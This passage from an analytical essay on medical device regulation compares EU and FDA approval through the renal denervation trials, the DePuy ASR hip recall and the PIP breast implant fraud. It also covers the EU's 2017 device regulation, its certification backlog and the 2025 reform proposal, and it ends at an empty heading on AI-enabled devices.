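Renal denervation is meant for people whose blood pressure stays high despite several drugs. A doctor threads a catheter into the kidney arteries and uses radio-frequency energy to destroy nerves that help keep the pressure up. Europe approved it in 2010. Cohen reports that in 2013 Eucomed, the European device industry's trade association, cited denervation and the aortic valve as treatments that Europeans had at least three years before Americans. It said seven million Americans were waiting for denervation.

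The evidence then came mainly from two trials, SYMPLICITY HTN-1 and HTN-2. HTN-1 had no control group, and *Effectiveness of renal denervation in the treatment of hypertension* lists several other reasons why its patients' blood pressure might have fallen. The patients kept taking their drugs, their doctors could change the prescription during the extended follow-up, and people often become less nervous about having their blood pressure taken. HTN-2 randomised its patients, but they knew whether they had received the procedure.

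The data from both trials contained a warning sign. In HTN-2, systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) fell by 32 mm Hg in the doctor's office but by only 11 on monitors that patients wore during ordinary life, according to *Role of the Sympathetic Nervous System and Its Modulation in Renal Hypertension*. Critics suspected *regression to the mean*. Trials recruit people whose readings are unusually high, and many of those would have come down even without treatment.

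The American trial, HTN-3, used a sham procedure to test for this. *The Implementation of Renal Denervation in the Management of Resistant Hypertension* explains that doctors imaged every patient's kidney arteries but destroyed the nerves in only one group. *A clinician's perspective of the role of renal sympathetic nerves in hypertension* gives the results for the trial's 535 patients.

| Trial | Comparison group | Fall in systolic pressure with denervation | Change in comparison group |
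|---|---|---|---|
| HTN-1 | None | 27 mm Hg at 12 months | None measured |
| HTN-2 | Drugs alone, patients aware | 32 mm Hg at 6 months | Rise of 1 mm Hg |
| HTN-3 | Sham procedure, patients unaware | 14.1 mm Hg at 6 months | Fall of 11.7 mm Hg |

The sham group, whose nerves were left intact, had about five sixths as much improvement as the treated group. The 2.4 mm Hg difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The difference on the portable monitors was not significant either, with pressure falling by 7 mm Hg with denervation and 5 mm Hg without.

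HTN-3 may have underestimated the effect of denervation because the procedure was done badly. *Advances in the Treatment Strategies in Hypertension* points out that 34% of the doctors had done it only once before, and that in 75% of cases they did not treat every part of the artery. Later trials with sham groups found "a smaller but real effect", according to *Mechanism-defined secondary hypertension enables precision diagnosis and treatment*, and the FDA approved newer denervation devices in 2023.

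Europeans therefore had the treatment thirteen years earlier, but early access was worth much less than Eucomed suggested. Patients in 2010 got an early version whose benefit was too small for a sham-controlled trial of 535 people to detect. Few patients could get it easily, because by 2013 only Germany and Austria fully reimbursed it. Patients also had cheaper options. In a trial of 314 people with the same condition, an old drug called spironolactone lowered systolic pressure by 8.7 mm Hg more than a placebo. Without the sham-controlled trial, doctors would probably have kept believing that the procedure lowered systolic pressure by about 30 mm Hg.

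### The FDA's list of European approvals

In 2012 the FDA tried to show that cases like these were common by compiling a report on twelve types of device that Europe had approved and the United States had not. The list in Star Tribune's *Dubious devices?* (2012) includes a sealant for lung incisions, a glucose monitor, a breast cancer detector, more than 160 skin fillers, and the CoStar stent. Grennan and Town say the report found that four of these types had seriously harmed patients and that the other eight would not have met the FDA's standard for effectiveness. According to FDAnews' *EU-Style Device Approval Poses Patient Safety Risks, FDA Says* (2012), the agency argued that Europe's limited testing could miss both kinds of problem, and that the lack of central European records made dangerous devices hard to spot after approval.

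Industry replied that the FDA had chosen its cases selectively. Ralph Hall, a law professor who consulted for device companies, called the report political and one-sided because it looked only at European failures, some of them more than 15 years old (Spencer and Walsh 2012, *FDA rips Europe's system for medical device reviews*). BCG added that the report gave no failure rate, and calculated that twelve devices would be less than 2% of premarket approvals in the period.

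Hall's criticism is fair, because a list of failures proves that false approvals happened but doesn't show how often, or how many good devices Americans were waiting for. BCG's percentage doesn't give the failure rate either, because it divides European failures by American approvals rather than by the number of high-risk devices approved in Europe, which nobody had counted. It also treats each entry as one device, although one of the twelve entries covers at least a dozen brands of *PFO occluder*, an implant that closes a small hole in the heart to prevent strokes.

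The occluders are a good example of the harm a false approval can do. Spencer and Walsh describe a trial of one brand that took nine years to report and found the implant no better than aspirin at preventing further strokes, and more likely to cause irregular heartbeats. A neurologist's editorial on the trial put worldwide spending on the procedure over those nine years at $400 million. But the FDA approved a different occluder in 2016, after longer follow-up of its own trial, and in 2018 it approved the emphysema valve on the 2012 list. For those two products, the lack of American approval in 2012 reflected unfinished evidence rather than a useless device.

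CorCap, a mesh bag that surgeons fitted around a failing heart, is harder to classify. It was on sale in Europe for years, and nobody disputed that surgeons could implant it safely. Its maker spent six years, and more than a million dollars a month on trial staff alone, trying to show the FDA that the device worked better than drugs, but failed and went out of business. If CorCap did nothing for patients, the FDA spared Americans a pointless operation. But it may have had a modest benefit that the trial was too small to detect, in which case Americans permanently lost a useful treatment. The FDA counted the case as a success, which assumes that CorCap had no benefit.

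### When more testing is worth the delay

These cases suggest a simple rule. Suppose a new product has a probability *p* of doing net harm, which averages *h* per patient, and otherwise brings an average benefit of *b*. A trial would delay it by *T* years. Without the trial, a harmful product would stay in use for *L* years before doctors gave it up. If the number of patients is the same every year, the trial is worth its delay when

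p × h × L > (1 − p) × b × T

The left side is the expected harm that the trial prevents, and the right side is the expected benefit that patients lose by waiting. If a product would stay in use for ten years and its harm and benefit would be equal in size, a four-year trial is worthwhile when the chance of net harm is above 29%. If the benefit is only a tenth as large as the harm, because patients already have a good alternative, the threshold drops to 4%. If harm and benefit are equal but doctors would notice the harm and abandon the product within two years, the threshold is 67%.

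Denervation was close to the second example. The benefit of the early version was small at best, patients had other drugs to try, and doctors couldn't tell from ordinary practice that most of the improvement would have happened anyway. Inoperable valve patients had much more to lose by waiting. Their best hope of a shorter delay was a faster decision after the trial, since skipping it would have left doctors without the evidence. Grennan and Town apply the same logic month by month and argue that testing should continue until the value of one more month's information equals the value of the newer products that patients miss in that month.

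The rule assumes that the trial's result is correct, which may not be true of HTN-3, and that doctors act on it. It needs a common scale for different harms, so that a regulator can weigh strokes against deaths. It leaves out companies that abandon or never start a product because they can't afford the trial. It also assumes that the product sold after the trial is the one tested, which is roughly true of a stent but would not be true of a frontier AI model.

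## The DePuy ASR hip and PIP breast implants

European assessors let through both the PIP breast implants and the DePuy ASR hip, which failed for different reasons. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, held a European certificate for implants filled with one silicone gel but filled many of them with another, so the product on sale was not always the one assessed. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold its hip as designed, but the design wore badly inside patients. In the United States, the FDA cleared one version of the hip and never approved the other, and PIP had left the market before its fraud began.

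### Three decisions about one hip design

In a conventional hip replacement, a metal ball turns in a plastic cup, which gradually wears away. The ASR's ball and cup were both made of cobalt chrome. In theory, a film of fluid keeps two very smooth metal surfaces apart, so they hardly wear. DePuy made two versions. For the *resurfacing* version, the surgeon caps the top of the thigh bone with metal. For the total hip, the ASR XL, the surgeon cuts off the top of the bone and fits a metal ball on a stem.

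*Out of joint* (Cohen, 2011) reconstructs the history from company emails, public documents and interviews. Both versions of the hip went on sale in Europe in 2003. European rules then put resurfacing implants in class IIb, the second-highest risk class, so DePuy did not have to try them in patients first. It tested the hip on machines that simulate the movement of a joint, and met the European standards for such tests. The notified body was BSI, a British company. According to evidence in the UK Parliament's *Regulation of medical implants*, a notified body for class IIb implants typically visited the factory every year and read a sample of files from the maker's range. It had to review every product's file only for class III implants. BSI and DePuy kept the hip's file confidential, so outsiders cannot check what BSI saw.

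In the United States, the two versions took different routes. The FDA cleared the total hip through 510(k) on 5 August 2005, although DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005) lists it as class III, the class that normally needs premarket approval. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg's *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013) explains that when Congress created the three classes in 1976, it temporarily let some class III devices use the 510(k) route. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to set a timetable for ending this exception, but in December 2012, 19 types of class III device could still use it, including metal-on-metal hips.

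Resurfacing was a new technique, so the FDA required premarket approval and a clinical trial. Tony Nargol, one of the trial's surgeons, reported fractures in the neck of the thigh bone, just below the metal cap. The FDA asked DePuy why a surgeon with his long experience of resurfacing had the highest fracture rate in the study. A French health agency later reported that 4.9% of the trial's ASR patients had a fracture within two years. Cohen writes that experienced surgeons should see at most 1% a year. The agency refused to pay for the implant in 2008.

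In 2009 the FDA wrote to DePuy again to ask for more safety data. *Hip Device Phaseout Followed F.D.A. Data Request* (Meier, 2012) reports that blood tests of some patients showed a "high concentration of metal ions" and that results from other countries were somewhat worse than those the company had submitted. Within weeks of the letter, executives decided to phase out the implant and sell the remaining stock. DePuy told Cohen that it had phased out the ASR for business reasons, not because of safety concerns. It withdrew its application, and the FDA never approved the resurfacing version.

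The FDA did approve a very similar product, the Birmingham Hip Resurfacing, in 2006, so it was not refusing all metal resurfacing implants. But the Birmingham hip had been on sale in Europe since 1997, and Americans waited nine years for what turned out to be the better design.

### The chain of equivalence claims

DePuy's 2005 application for the ASR XL named as predicates metal-on-metal cups made by DePuy and a competitor, Wright Medical, along with a set of DePuy heads and adapter sleeves. DePuy and other companies had obtained clearance for earlier devices in the same way, by comparing them with still older ones.

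Ardaugh and colleagues used FDA records to trace these claims back from the version of the XL cleared in July 2008. They found 95 devices spanning more than five decades, including 52 hip socket components and 15 heads and sleeves. The chain ends with devices sold before 1976, the year the FDA began premarket review of devices. Many of the predicates had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and surgeons had stopped using some because they performed poorly. Even a recalled device could serve as a predicate, unless the FDA had formally removed it from the market or a court had ruled against it.

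Small differences can add up to a large change over a long chain of predicates. If each new device differed from its predicate by 5% in some dimension, ten steps in the same direction would produce a difference of 63%, although no reviewer had compared two devices more than 5% apart. A maker could also take the cup from one predicate and the head from another, even if nobody had tested the combination in a patient. And equivalence to a predicate provides little assurance if nobody knows how well the predicate works.

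The ASR's design differences mattered. At a debate in Helsinki in 2005, Derek McMinn, who had designed the Birmingham hip, criticised the ASR's shallow cup and the rim inside it, which he said could increase wear. McMinn had an obvious commercial interest, but in 2008 David Langton, a researcher who worked with Nargol, presented evidence from patients that the edge of the shallow cup was rubbing against the ball. The debris destroyed muscle and soft tissue around the joint.

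In July 2008, DePuy obtained FDA clearance for an ASR device by citing predicates that included two earlier ASR cups, according to Innolitics, a firm that republishes FDA records. The Australian joint registry had reported a high failure rate for the ASR in 2007.

### Warnings from joint registries

A joint registry records which implant each patient gets and whether a surgeon later has to replace it, an operation called a *revision*. It can therefore compare brands across a whole country, even when a patient's second operation is at a different hospital. Australia's registry looks for "outliers", implants with at least twice the revision rate of others in their class. A revision rate of about 1% a year is normal for hips, and Cohen collected much higher figures for the ASR.

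| Reported | By | Share of ASR hips revised |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Australian registry | 5.2% at two years |
| April 2010 | Nargol and Langton's hospital | 15% at five years |
| August 2010 | National Joint Registry, England and Wales | 12% (resurfacing) and 13% (XL) at five years |
| March 2011 | British Orthopaedic Association | From 21% at four years to 49% at six (XL) |

The last row shows how much results varied between groups of patients. The higher figures may come from hospitals that looked harder for damage. Jin, Ran and colleagues (2019), in *The 10-year outcomes of the ASR XL Acetabular System*, found a rate between these extremes at one Chinese centre, with 18 of 74 hips revised after an average of about seven years. Ardaugh and colleagues note that the British figure of 13% was more than four times the rate for all hip replacements.

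DePuy had sold more than 93,000 ASR implants by the time it recalled them worldwide in August 2010. If the British five-year rates applied to all of them, about 9,000 more patients needed a second operation within five years than would have with an average hip implant. Revision surgery is riskier than a first replacement and more likely to fail.

The recall came three years after the first Australian report. Stephen Graves, the registry's director, told a meeting that the registry had warned DePuy and the Australian regulator 17 times between 2007 and 2009. DePuy blamed surgeons for putting the cup in at the wrong angle or for lacking experience. The registry checked this and found that surgeons who did many of the operations had the same failure rate as those who did few. DePuy sent out a paper by one of the hip's designers that disputed the Australian figures. The designer received just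 over $500,000 in royalties in 2009–10.

Australian surgeons used the ASR less as the reports accumulated, and DePuy withdrew it from Australia at the end of 2009, citing "declining demand". Surgeons elsewhere kept implanting it. In April 2010 Nargol and Langton took their results to the British regulator, the MHRA, and asked it to ban the hip. They say officials replied that the agency would be sued. The MHRA told Cohen that the threat of legal action would never influence it. It issued an alert about metal-on-metal hips in general. The United States had no national registry, and the FDA did not order makers of these hips to study their patients until May 2011, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012).

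The MHRA believed, with some justification, that trials before sale might be too small and short to find such problems. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a two-year revision rate of 5.2% from the normal 2%, a randomised trial would need about 540 patients in each group. With five years of follow-up and rates of 13% and 3%, about 110 in each group would be enough, but patients would wait three years longer for a good hip. However, revision is a late sign of failure, and a trial can find other problems, as the American trial did with fractures and metal in the blood. Ardaugh and colleagues, quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, add that the Australian data showed the ASR doing worse than conventional hips after only nine months.

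Recall statistics understate the ASR hip's failure. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) places the recall in the middle of the agency's three grades of severity. A study that counts only class I recalls, the most serious grade, would omit a failure that one senior surgeon described to Cohen as one of the biggest disasters in orthopaedic history.

### PIP's certificate and its gel

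PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. In October 1997, it first approved PIP's system for designing, making and inspecting implants. After the EU moved breast implants into class III, TÜV also had to examine the implants' design. PIP submitted its design file on 25 February 2004 and received a certificate 19 days later, according to the French supreme court's judgment in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (Cour de cassation, 2023).

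The file specified a medical-grade gel from NuSil, an American supplier. By then PIP had been using another gel for more than a year. A criminal investigation dated the start of the fraud to October 2002. Howe (2012) reports in *Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) silicone breast implants* that PIP still filled some implants with NuSil gel, but for others it made its own from materials not intended for medical use. Howe, a British health minister, had led a review of how the MHRA and his department handled the case.

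TÜV's auditors made 13 visits to PIP between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper. They read PIP's documents and checked its procedures, including those of the purchasing department. They announced their visits, and employees hid the unapproved gel beforehand. A commercial court in Toulon found that TÜV had never taken an implant from the production line for analysis or visited NuSil. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) argues that the rules required TÜV to verify the maker's procedures, "not to test the final products".

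PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its computer records but did not invent purchases of NuSil gel to replace them. In 2004 it bought no NuSil gel, yet it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it, as many as in the previous three years together. Anyone who compared the two figures would have seen that something was wrong. TÜV's auditors were at PIP from 24 to 26 November that year.

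French government inspectors discovered the other gel in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received the implants, according to FDAnews. About 30,000 of them were French, and more than 18,000 of those women had their implants removed by 2018. Health authorities recommended removal because the implants could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation.

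From 1992 to 2006, the FDA banned silicone-gel implants from all makers for most women because of safety concerns unrelated to the fraud, so American women did not get PIP's gel implants. PIP sold saline implants in the United States instead. TradeArabia's *FDA warned PIP on breast implants in 2000* (2011) reports that these went on sale in 1996 through 510(k), without clinical trials, and that PIP had sold 35,000 by 2000. The FDA then decided that saline implants needed premarket approval. In March 2000, its outside experts recommended approving two other companies' implants and rejecting PIP's, because PIP had followed too few patients for too short a time.

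Two months later an FDA investigator inspected the French factory where PIP also made its silicone implants. The agency's warning letter cited at least 11 departures from good manufacturing practice. PIP had not investigated why implants deflated, had failed to report more than 120 complaints, and had no process for ensuring that finished implants met their specifications. Medical Xpress' *US warned French implant maker as far back as 2000* (2011) quotes the agency as writing that the faults "may be symptomatic of serious underlying problems". PIP had already stopped its American sales.

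### What a notified body owes patients

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV could have discovered the fraud by looking at delivery notes and invoices. Germany's federal court asked the EU's highest court what the 1993 directive required. The EU court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read a maker's business records, but that if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment in Case C-219/15*, 2017). The court added that the role of notified bodies is to protect patients, but left national law to determine when patients could claim damages.

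Under the ruling, an assessor need not examine business records until something looks wrong, but the first sign of a problem may be in those records. The Cour de cassation addressed this gap by looking at what TÜV's auditors had done. They had already checked PIP's purchasing department, and some had told investigators that verifying the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit. They should therefore have noticed the missing NuSil purchases, which should have led to an unannounced visit. They would have found the other gel on such a visit, because employees hid it only when they expected an audit. Asking NuSil how much it had delivered would also have exposed the problem.

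TÜV's lawyers replied that the comparison was harder than it sounds, because an auditor would have had to pick out one gel from many materials, work out how much each type of implant needed, and allow for stocks and cancelled orders. They also said that PIP's rupture rate had stayed around 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, in line with other makers'. Their defence is reasonable for a year in which purchases were low, but less so for 2004, when there were none.

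French courts took more than a decade to reach this position. In 2013 the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay each claimant 3,000 euros, an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, and the Cour de cassation annulled that reversal in 2018, according to a government answer to the Assemblée nationale. In May 2023 the Cour de cassation made the finding of negligence final for TÜV and its French sister company in the case it had reviewed, but sent the question of damages to an appeal court in Lyon. The lower court had held TÜV responsible for implants certified from April 2001, which was before the fraud began and more than three years before the auditors could have noticed the missing purchases. The starting date largely determines which women can claim, and a Paris court had set a later one, September 2006, in a separate case.

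Some payments have exceeded the first awards. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that an appeal court awarded 13 women an average of 16,555 euros each in February 2023. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two more rulings by the Cour de cassation, from January and June 2024, which held that the certifier could be liable for inspections it should have made. TÜV stresses that French criminal courts found it was a victim of PIP's fraud. These findings can both be true, since PIP deceived its auditors and they missed a discrepancy they should have seen.

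### What a risk-benefit review would have caught

The ASR reached patients because the requirements were weak. Even if BSI had been completely independent of DePuy, it could have passed the hip, because the rules for class IIb devices did not require a trial in patients. The FDA was independent and still cleared the XL, because 510(k) did not require a trial either. When the agency did require one, for the resurfacing version, it found enough problems to withhold approval. This is good evidence that risk-benefit review works against a weak design, but it comes from one product, and some surgeons still used the implant off label (outside any approved use). Reviewers would also have learned little about the XL from the fractures, because in a total hip replacement the surgeon removes the neck of the bone. A trial of the XL would have had to detect the metal debris.

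It is harder to tell how much TÜV's commercial relationship with PIP contributed. PIP chose and paid TÜV, and an assessor that can lose a client has less reason to make unannounced visits or look for discrepancies. But the Cour de cassation found TÜV negligent and did not find that it had been lenient to keep its fees. Public authorities also missed the fraud for years. In 2007 the MHRA raised concerns with TÜV about PIP's handling of complaints and accepted TÜV's reassurance. Replacing the requirements with a risk-benefit test would not remove the conflict of interest if the company still chose who applied the test. Under either test, the conflict would be removed if a public agency did the assessment or if someone other than the maker assigned the assessor.

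A clinical trial would probably not have exposed PIP's fraud. PIP could have used NuSil gel in the trial implants, passed, and changed the gel afterwards. Finding such a switch requires unannounced visits, testing implants from the production line or the market, and comparing the company's purchases with its output. A conformity assessment can include all of these. The FDA's review might have kept PIP out of the US market, because the agency demanded clinical data that PIP could not supply and an FDA inspector found a badly run factory. But that was in 2000, so the inspector could not have found a gel that PIP began using in 2002. A company that planned the same fraud but had better paperwork might have won approval.

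Surveillance was slow in both cases, and a different premarket test would have helped only indirectly. Britain's breast implant registry closed in 2005 because too many women declined to have their details recorded. After that, the MHRA relied on incomplete incident reports, many of which came through PIP itself. For the ASR, the Australian registry gave a clear warning in 2007, but no regulator used it to bring about a worldwide withdrawal. The FDA can make follow-up studies a condition of premarket approval, as it did for the SAPIEN valve, but someone still has to act on the results.

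The FDA also had information that could have helped other countries. It published its warning letter to PIP in 2000, but European regulators took another decade to examine the company closely enough to find the gel. It did not publish its 2009 letter about the ASR, and Meier's newspaper, *The New York Times*, obtained it through a freedom of information request. Surgeons in the United States and abroad kept implanting ASR hips until the recall.

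## Europe's stricter device rules since 2017

After the PIP scandal and the failures of metal hips and surgical mesh, the EU replaced its 1993 directive with Regulation 2017/745. The new law kept conformity assessment, so a maker still chooses and pays a notified body, and no government agency has to approve an ordinary device. But the requirements are stricter, and public authorities supervise notified bodies more closely. The regulation is therefore a test of whether conformity assessment can be made safer without becoming risk-benefit approval. So far it has made certification much slower, and the European Commission has not been able to show that patients are safer.

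### What the regulation changed

Makers of implants and class III devices must normally run a clinical investigation, as they have had to since 2010, but the exceptions are narrower. A maker relying on studies of a competitor's device needs a contract giving it access to the competitor's technical file, which few competitors would sign. Makers must show that a device benefits patients, as well as being safe and performing as claimed. This is closer to the FDA's effectiveness requirement, although the regulation doesn't demand a randomised trial.

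Independent experts now review some of this evidence. Before certifying a new class III implant, or certain devices that deliver medicines, a notified body must usually send its clinical assessment to an EU expert panel. The panel may give an opinion, which the notified body can reject if it explains why. While the law was a draft, the European Parliament's health committee backed a tougher procedure. The head of the industry association Eucomed called it a "PMA in disguise carried out on a case-by-case basis", according to Citeline's *EU Parliament Panel OKs Pre-Market Review Process Derided By Industry*. The milder procedure in the final law affects few devices. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation* (2025) of the device regulations counts 77 submissions to the panels in 2024, including some for diagnostic tests, and 31 opinions since the panels began.

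Each country designated its own notified bodies under the directive. A joint team of Commission and national experts now also examines every candidate. National authorities supervise the bodies after designation without direct central oversight, and the Commission found that their procedures still differ.

Notified bodies must also carry out unannounced audits at least once every five years and test product samples against the approved design. PIP's fraud lasted more than seven years, so this rule would have required at least one unannounced audit during that time.

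Finally, the regulation created a public database, Eudamed, to list devices, certificates, clinical investigations and safety incidents. In 2017 the Commission expected it to be complete and mandatory between 2022 and 2024. Under a revised timetable, four of its six parts became mandatory on 28 May 2026. The incident part, which researchers would need to compare recall rates, comes later.

### Notified bodies and certificates

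Every notified body had to apply for designation again. Europe had about eighty in 2012. By October 2025, 51 were designated under the regulation, six of them new, and 12 more applications were pending. Designation took 1,041 days on average, though the most recent took 745. The drop in numbers overstates the loss of capacity, because some of the original eighty were tiny. According to the European Commission, the bodies designated for medical devices now have about as much capacity as those under the old law did.

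The Commission also pays for regular surveys of all notified bodies. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) gives running totals up to February 2026.

| Date | Applications | Certificates | Certificates per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 1,840 | 224 | 12 |
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 | 25 |
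| October 2023 | 17,846 | 5,599 | 31 |
| October 2024 | 28,037 | 10,497 | 37 |
| October 2025 | 33,107 | 17,507 | 53 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 | 55 |

The total number of applications fell slightly at the end because a few bodies changed how they count. The *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, gives almost the same ratio, with 13,953 certificates and 25,978 applications at the end of 2025. It covers 41 of the 52 bodies then designated.

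The difference of 15,000 between the two totals doesn't measure the backlog, because the applications include 9,724 requests to change an existing certificate, 989 refusals, and an unknown number that makers withdrew, and one application can lead to several certificates. The trend is more informative. Between October 2024 and October 2025, total applications rose by about 5,100 and total certificates by about 7,000, so notified bodies were probably catching up, even if changes in counting account for part of the difference.

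Individual makers still wait a long time for certificates. In February 2026, 62% of the bodies that had issued certificates for a maker's quality system said a new one took 13 to 18 months from signing the contract, and 30% said 6 to 12 months. When the body also had to assess the product, as it does for class III devices, 51% said 13 to 18 months, 31% said 19 to 24 months, and 10% said more than two years.

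No one has a reliable count of the products that makers have withdrawn because of the regulation. The Commission can't yet say how many devices are on sale in Europe, and it has no good figure for how many were on sale before. *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (Eglovitch, 2026) cites a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission, which found that more than half of device companies in the EU had cut their product range. The Commission says this particularly affected devices for small groups of patients, which earn too little to cover the cost of certification. Eglovitch also reports Team-NB's industry figure of 1,090 device and diagnostic certificates withdrawn in 2025. The reasons included halted production and financial difficulty, but also poor assessments and failed unannounced audits, so some of these withdrawals were what the regulation was meant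 to achieve.

### The postponed deadlines

The regulation was due to apply from May 2020. The EU moved the date to May 2021 so that authorities and hospitals could deal with the pandemic. Older devices could stay on sale with certificates issued under the directive, but the certificates would expire by May 2024 at the latest.

By March 2023 notified bodies had issued only 2,951 certificates under the new rules. That month the EU extended the deadline to December 2027 for high-risk devices and December 2028 for the rest. To qualify, a maker had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024. Many applied close to that date, and the number of applications rose by 5,563 between February and June 2024, the largest increase between consecutive surveys.

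*Medical devices*, a commentary by the law firm A&O Shearman, attributes the repeated extensions to bottlenecks at notified bodies and adds that the extensions did not solve the remaining problems. By October 2024, political opinion had moved far enough since 2017 that the European Parliament passed a resolution titled *Urgent need to revise the medical devices regulation* (2024).

The extensions reduced the risk of shortages in hospitals but postponed much of the safety benefit. A hip implant certified under the directive can stay on sale until the end of 2027, more than ten years after the EU decided the directive was too weak.

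### Which market is faster now

European notified bodies now take about as long as the FDA to assess a high-risk device. In 2012, an industry-sponsored comparison by BCG put the average assessment at 3.4 months in Europe and 20.4 months in the United States. If European assessments now take 13 to 24 months, they take about 10 to 20 months longer than they did then.

This is probably enough to put the United States ahead for moderate-risk devices. In the *BMJ* study, Europe's median lead was only one month for devices that went through 510(k) clearance. For devices that needed premarket approval, the lead was about three years, so slower assessments alone would not have eliminated it. Europe may still be first for many of these devices, depending on how much longer makers now spend on trials before they apply to a notified body.

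The European Commission concludes that companies are increasingly launching new devices first outside Europe, particularly in the US, where they see approval as faster, more predictable and cheaper for small firms. In industry surveys of the early 2010s, companies had called Europe the predictable market. The Commission cites consultation replies, position papers and the EY study for its conclusion, rather than a comparison of approval dates like the one in the *BMJ* study. Companies that want lighter rules have a reason to emphasise launches elsewhere. In the public consultation, 87% of respondents disagreed that the device regulation had contributed to innovation, but the Commission warns that people with a negative view may have been more likely to reply.

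Other figures don't suggest an industry in decline. European device sales have grown by an average of 6% a year over the past decade, and the number of patents granted rose by 29.5% between 2017 and 2024. But these figures don't rule out a reversal in where companies launch first, because a company can patent a device in Europe and still sell it to Americans before Europeans.

### Whether patients are safer

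The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) credits the regulation with benefits for patients "through stronger safety requirements and oversight mechanisms". These measures were meant to make devices safer, but their adoption doesn't show that they worked, and the evaluation reports no measured fall in recalls or injuries.

Comparing device safety before and after the change would be difficult because nobody compiled EU-wide safety statistics under the directive, and countries differed in how they detected and followed up incidents. Better reporting could also make recalls rise at first even if devices were becoming safer.

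The European Commission points out that no major safety crisis has occurred since the regulation was introduced. This is weak evidence, because the ASR hip was on sale for seven years before its recall and PIP's fraud went undetected even longer. The regulation has applied only since May 2021, and many devices now in use entered the market under the directive.

It is also unclear whether makers are running more trials before sale. The number of applications for clinical investigations has stayed steady, although investigations for research and follow-up studies of devices already on sale have both increased. Makers could still be testing each device more thoroughly if they are launching fewer devices. Outsiders can't easily tell, because makers publish fewer than half of the reports and summaries of device investigations.

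### The new rules or the transition

The shortage of assessors was harmful because waiting for one produces no evidence. A month in a queue harms patients as much as an extra month of trial, but the trial at least makes doctors more certain of a device's quality, as in Grennan and Town's model of stents. A stricter test with too few assessors therefore delays devices before it makes them safer.

An alternative view, which the timetable supports, is that the test was reasonable but the EU planned the transition badly. Notified bodies could first apply for designation in November 2017. A body that applied immediately and took the average 1,041 days would have qualified in October 2020, five months after the regulation was originally due to apply. That average includes pandemic delays, but even the recent figure of 745 days would have left the body only about five months to certify devices.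 The EU also required new certificates for existing devices as well as new ones, so demand for assessors peaked while the fewest were available.

Makers caused some of the delay too. Only 14 of the 52 notified bodies told the Austrian National Public Health Institute that more than half of the applications they received were complete. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* summarises an earlier survey in the same series, from 2025, in which makers accounted for 58% of the time taken to get a certificate and notified bodies for 42%. Some of the makers' share was due to rules that were hard to follow. Authorities have issued more than 100 guidance documents since 2017, but only about 40% of respondents to the Commission's consultation thought they made the law clearer.

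The surveys don't show certification getting faster. It should have done so as notified bodies caught up if the transition were the only cause of the delays. In the 2025 survey that IPN summarises, 51% of bodies said a quality-system certificate took 13 to 18 months and 36% said 6 to 12. By February 2026 the shares were 62% and 30%, which is slightly slower. Bodies may have been describing all their work since designation rather than recent cases, so the figures could lag behind any improvement. But some of the extra time probably comes from the stricter test itself and will outlast the transition.

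Assessment capacity can also shrink again. According to Eglovitch's report on Team-NB's industry survey, notified bodies cut their own assessment staff by 8% and their subcontractors by 21% in 2025. Applications had fallen, and Team-NB expected them to keep falling until the EU voted on its next reform. A new assessor takes 12 to 18 months to train, so a sudden rise in applications could bring the bottleneck back.

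### The proposal to simplify the rules

On 16 December 2025 the Commission published that reform as a *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). It would keep notified bodies but give them less to do. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* lists the main changes: lower risk classes for some devices, no fixed recertification every five years, and special routes for breakthrough products. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) adds that notified bodies would have to complete assessments within time limits. The limits would not add assessors, so a body that is short of staff could meet them by turning work away or checking less carefully.

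The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) supports certificates without an expiry date and argues that the changes would preserve patient safety. Patients' groups are more cautious. In *Simplifying the EU medical devices framework* (2026), the International Diabetes Federation asks that safety remain at the centre of the reform.

In early December 2026 the proposal was not yet law, and Parliament and the Council still had to agree on a single text. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reported that Parliament's health committee had approved a version that largely kept the Commission's text, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote that month. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its own position on 8 December.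 Pharma Deutschland's *MDR-Reform*, an industry statement, criticizes the Council for keeping a duty to recertify. By contrast, TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* warns that fewer independent checks would leave gaps in safety. TÜV-Verband's members include notified bodies, which earn money from those checks, but the concern is reasonable. Dropping routine recertification would free assessors to look at new devices, but it would also remove a scheduled review of old ones while the incident database is still unfinished.

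## AI-enabled medical devices

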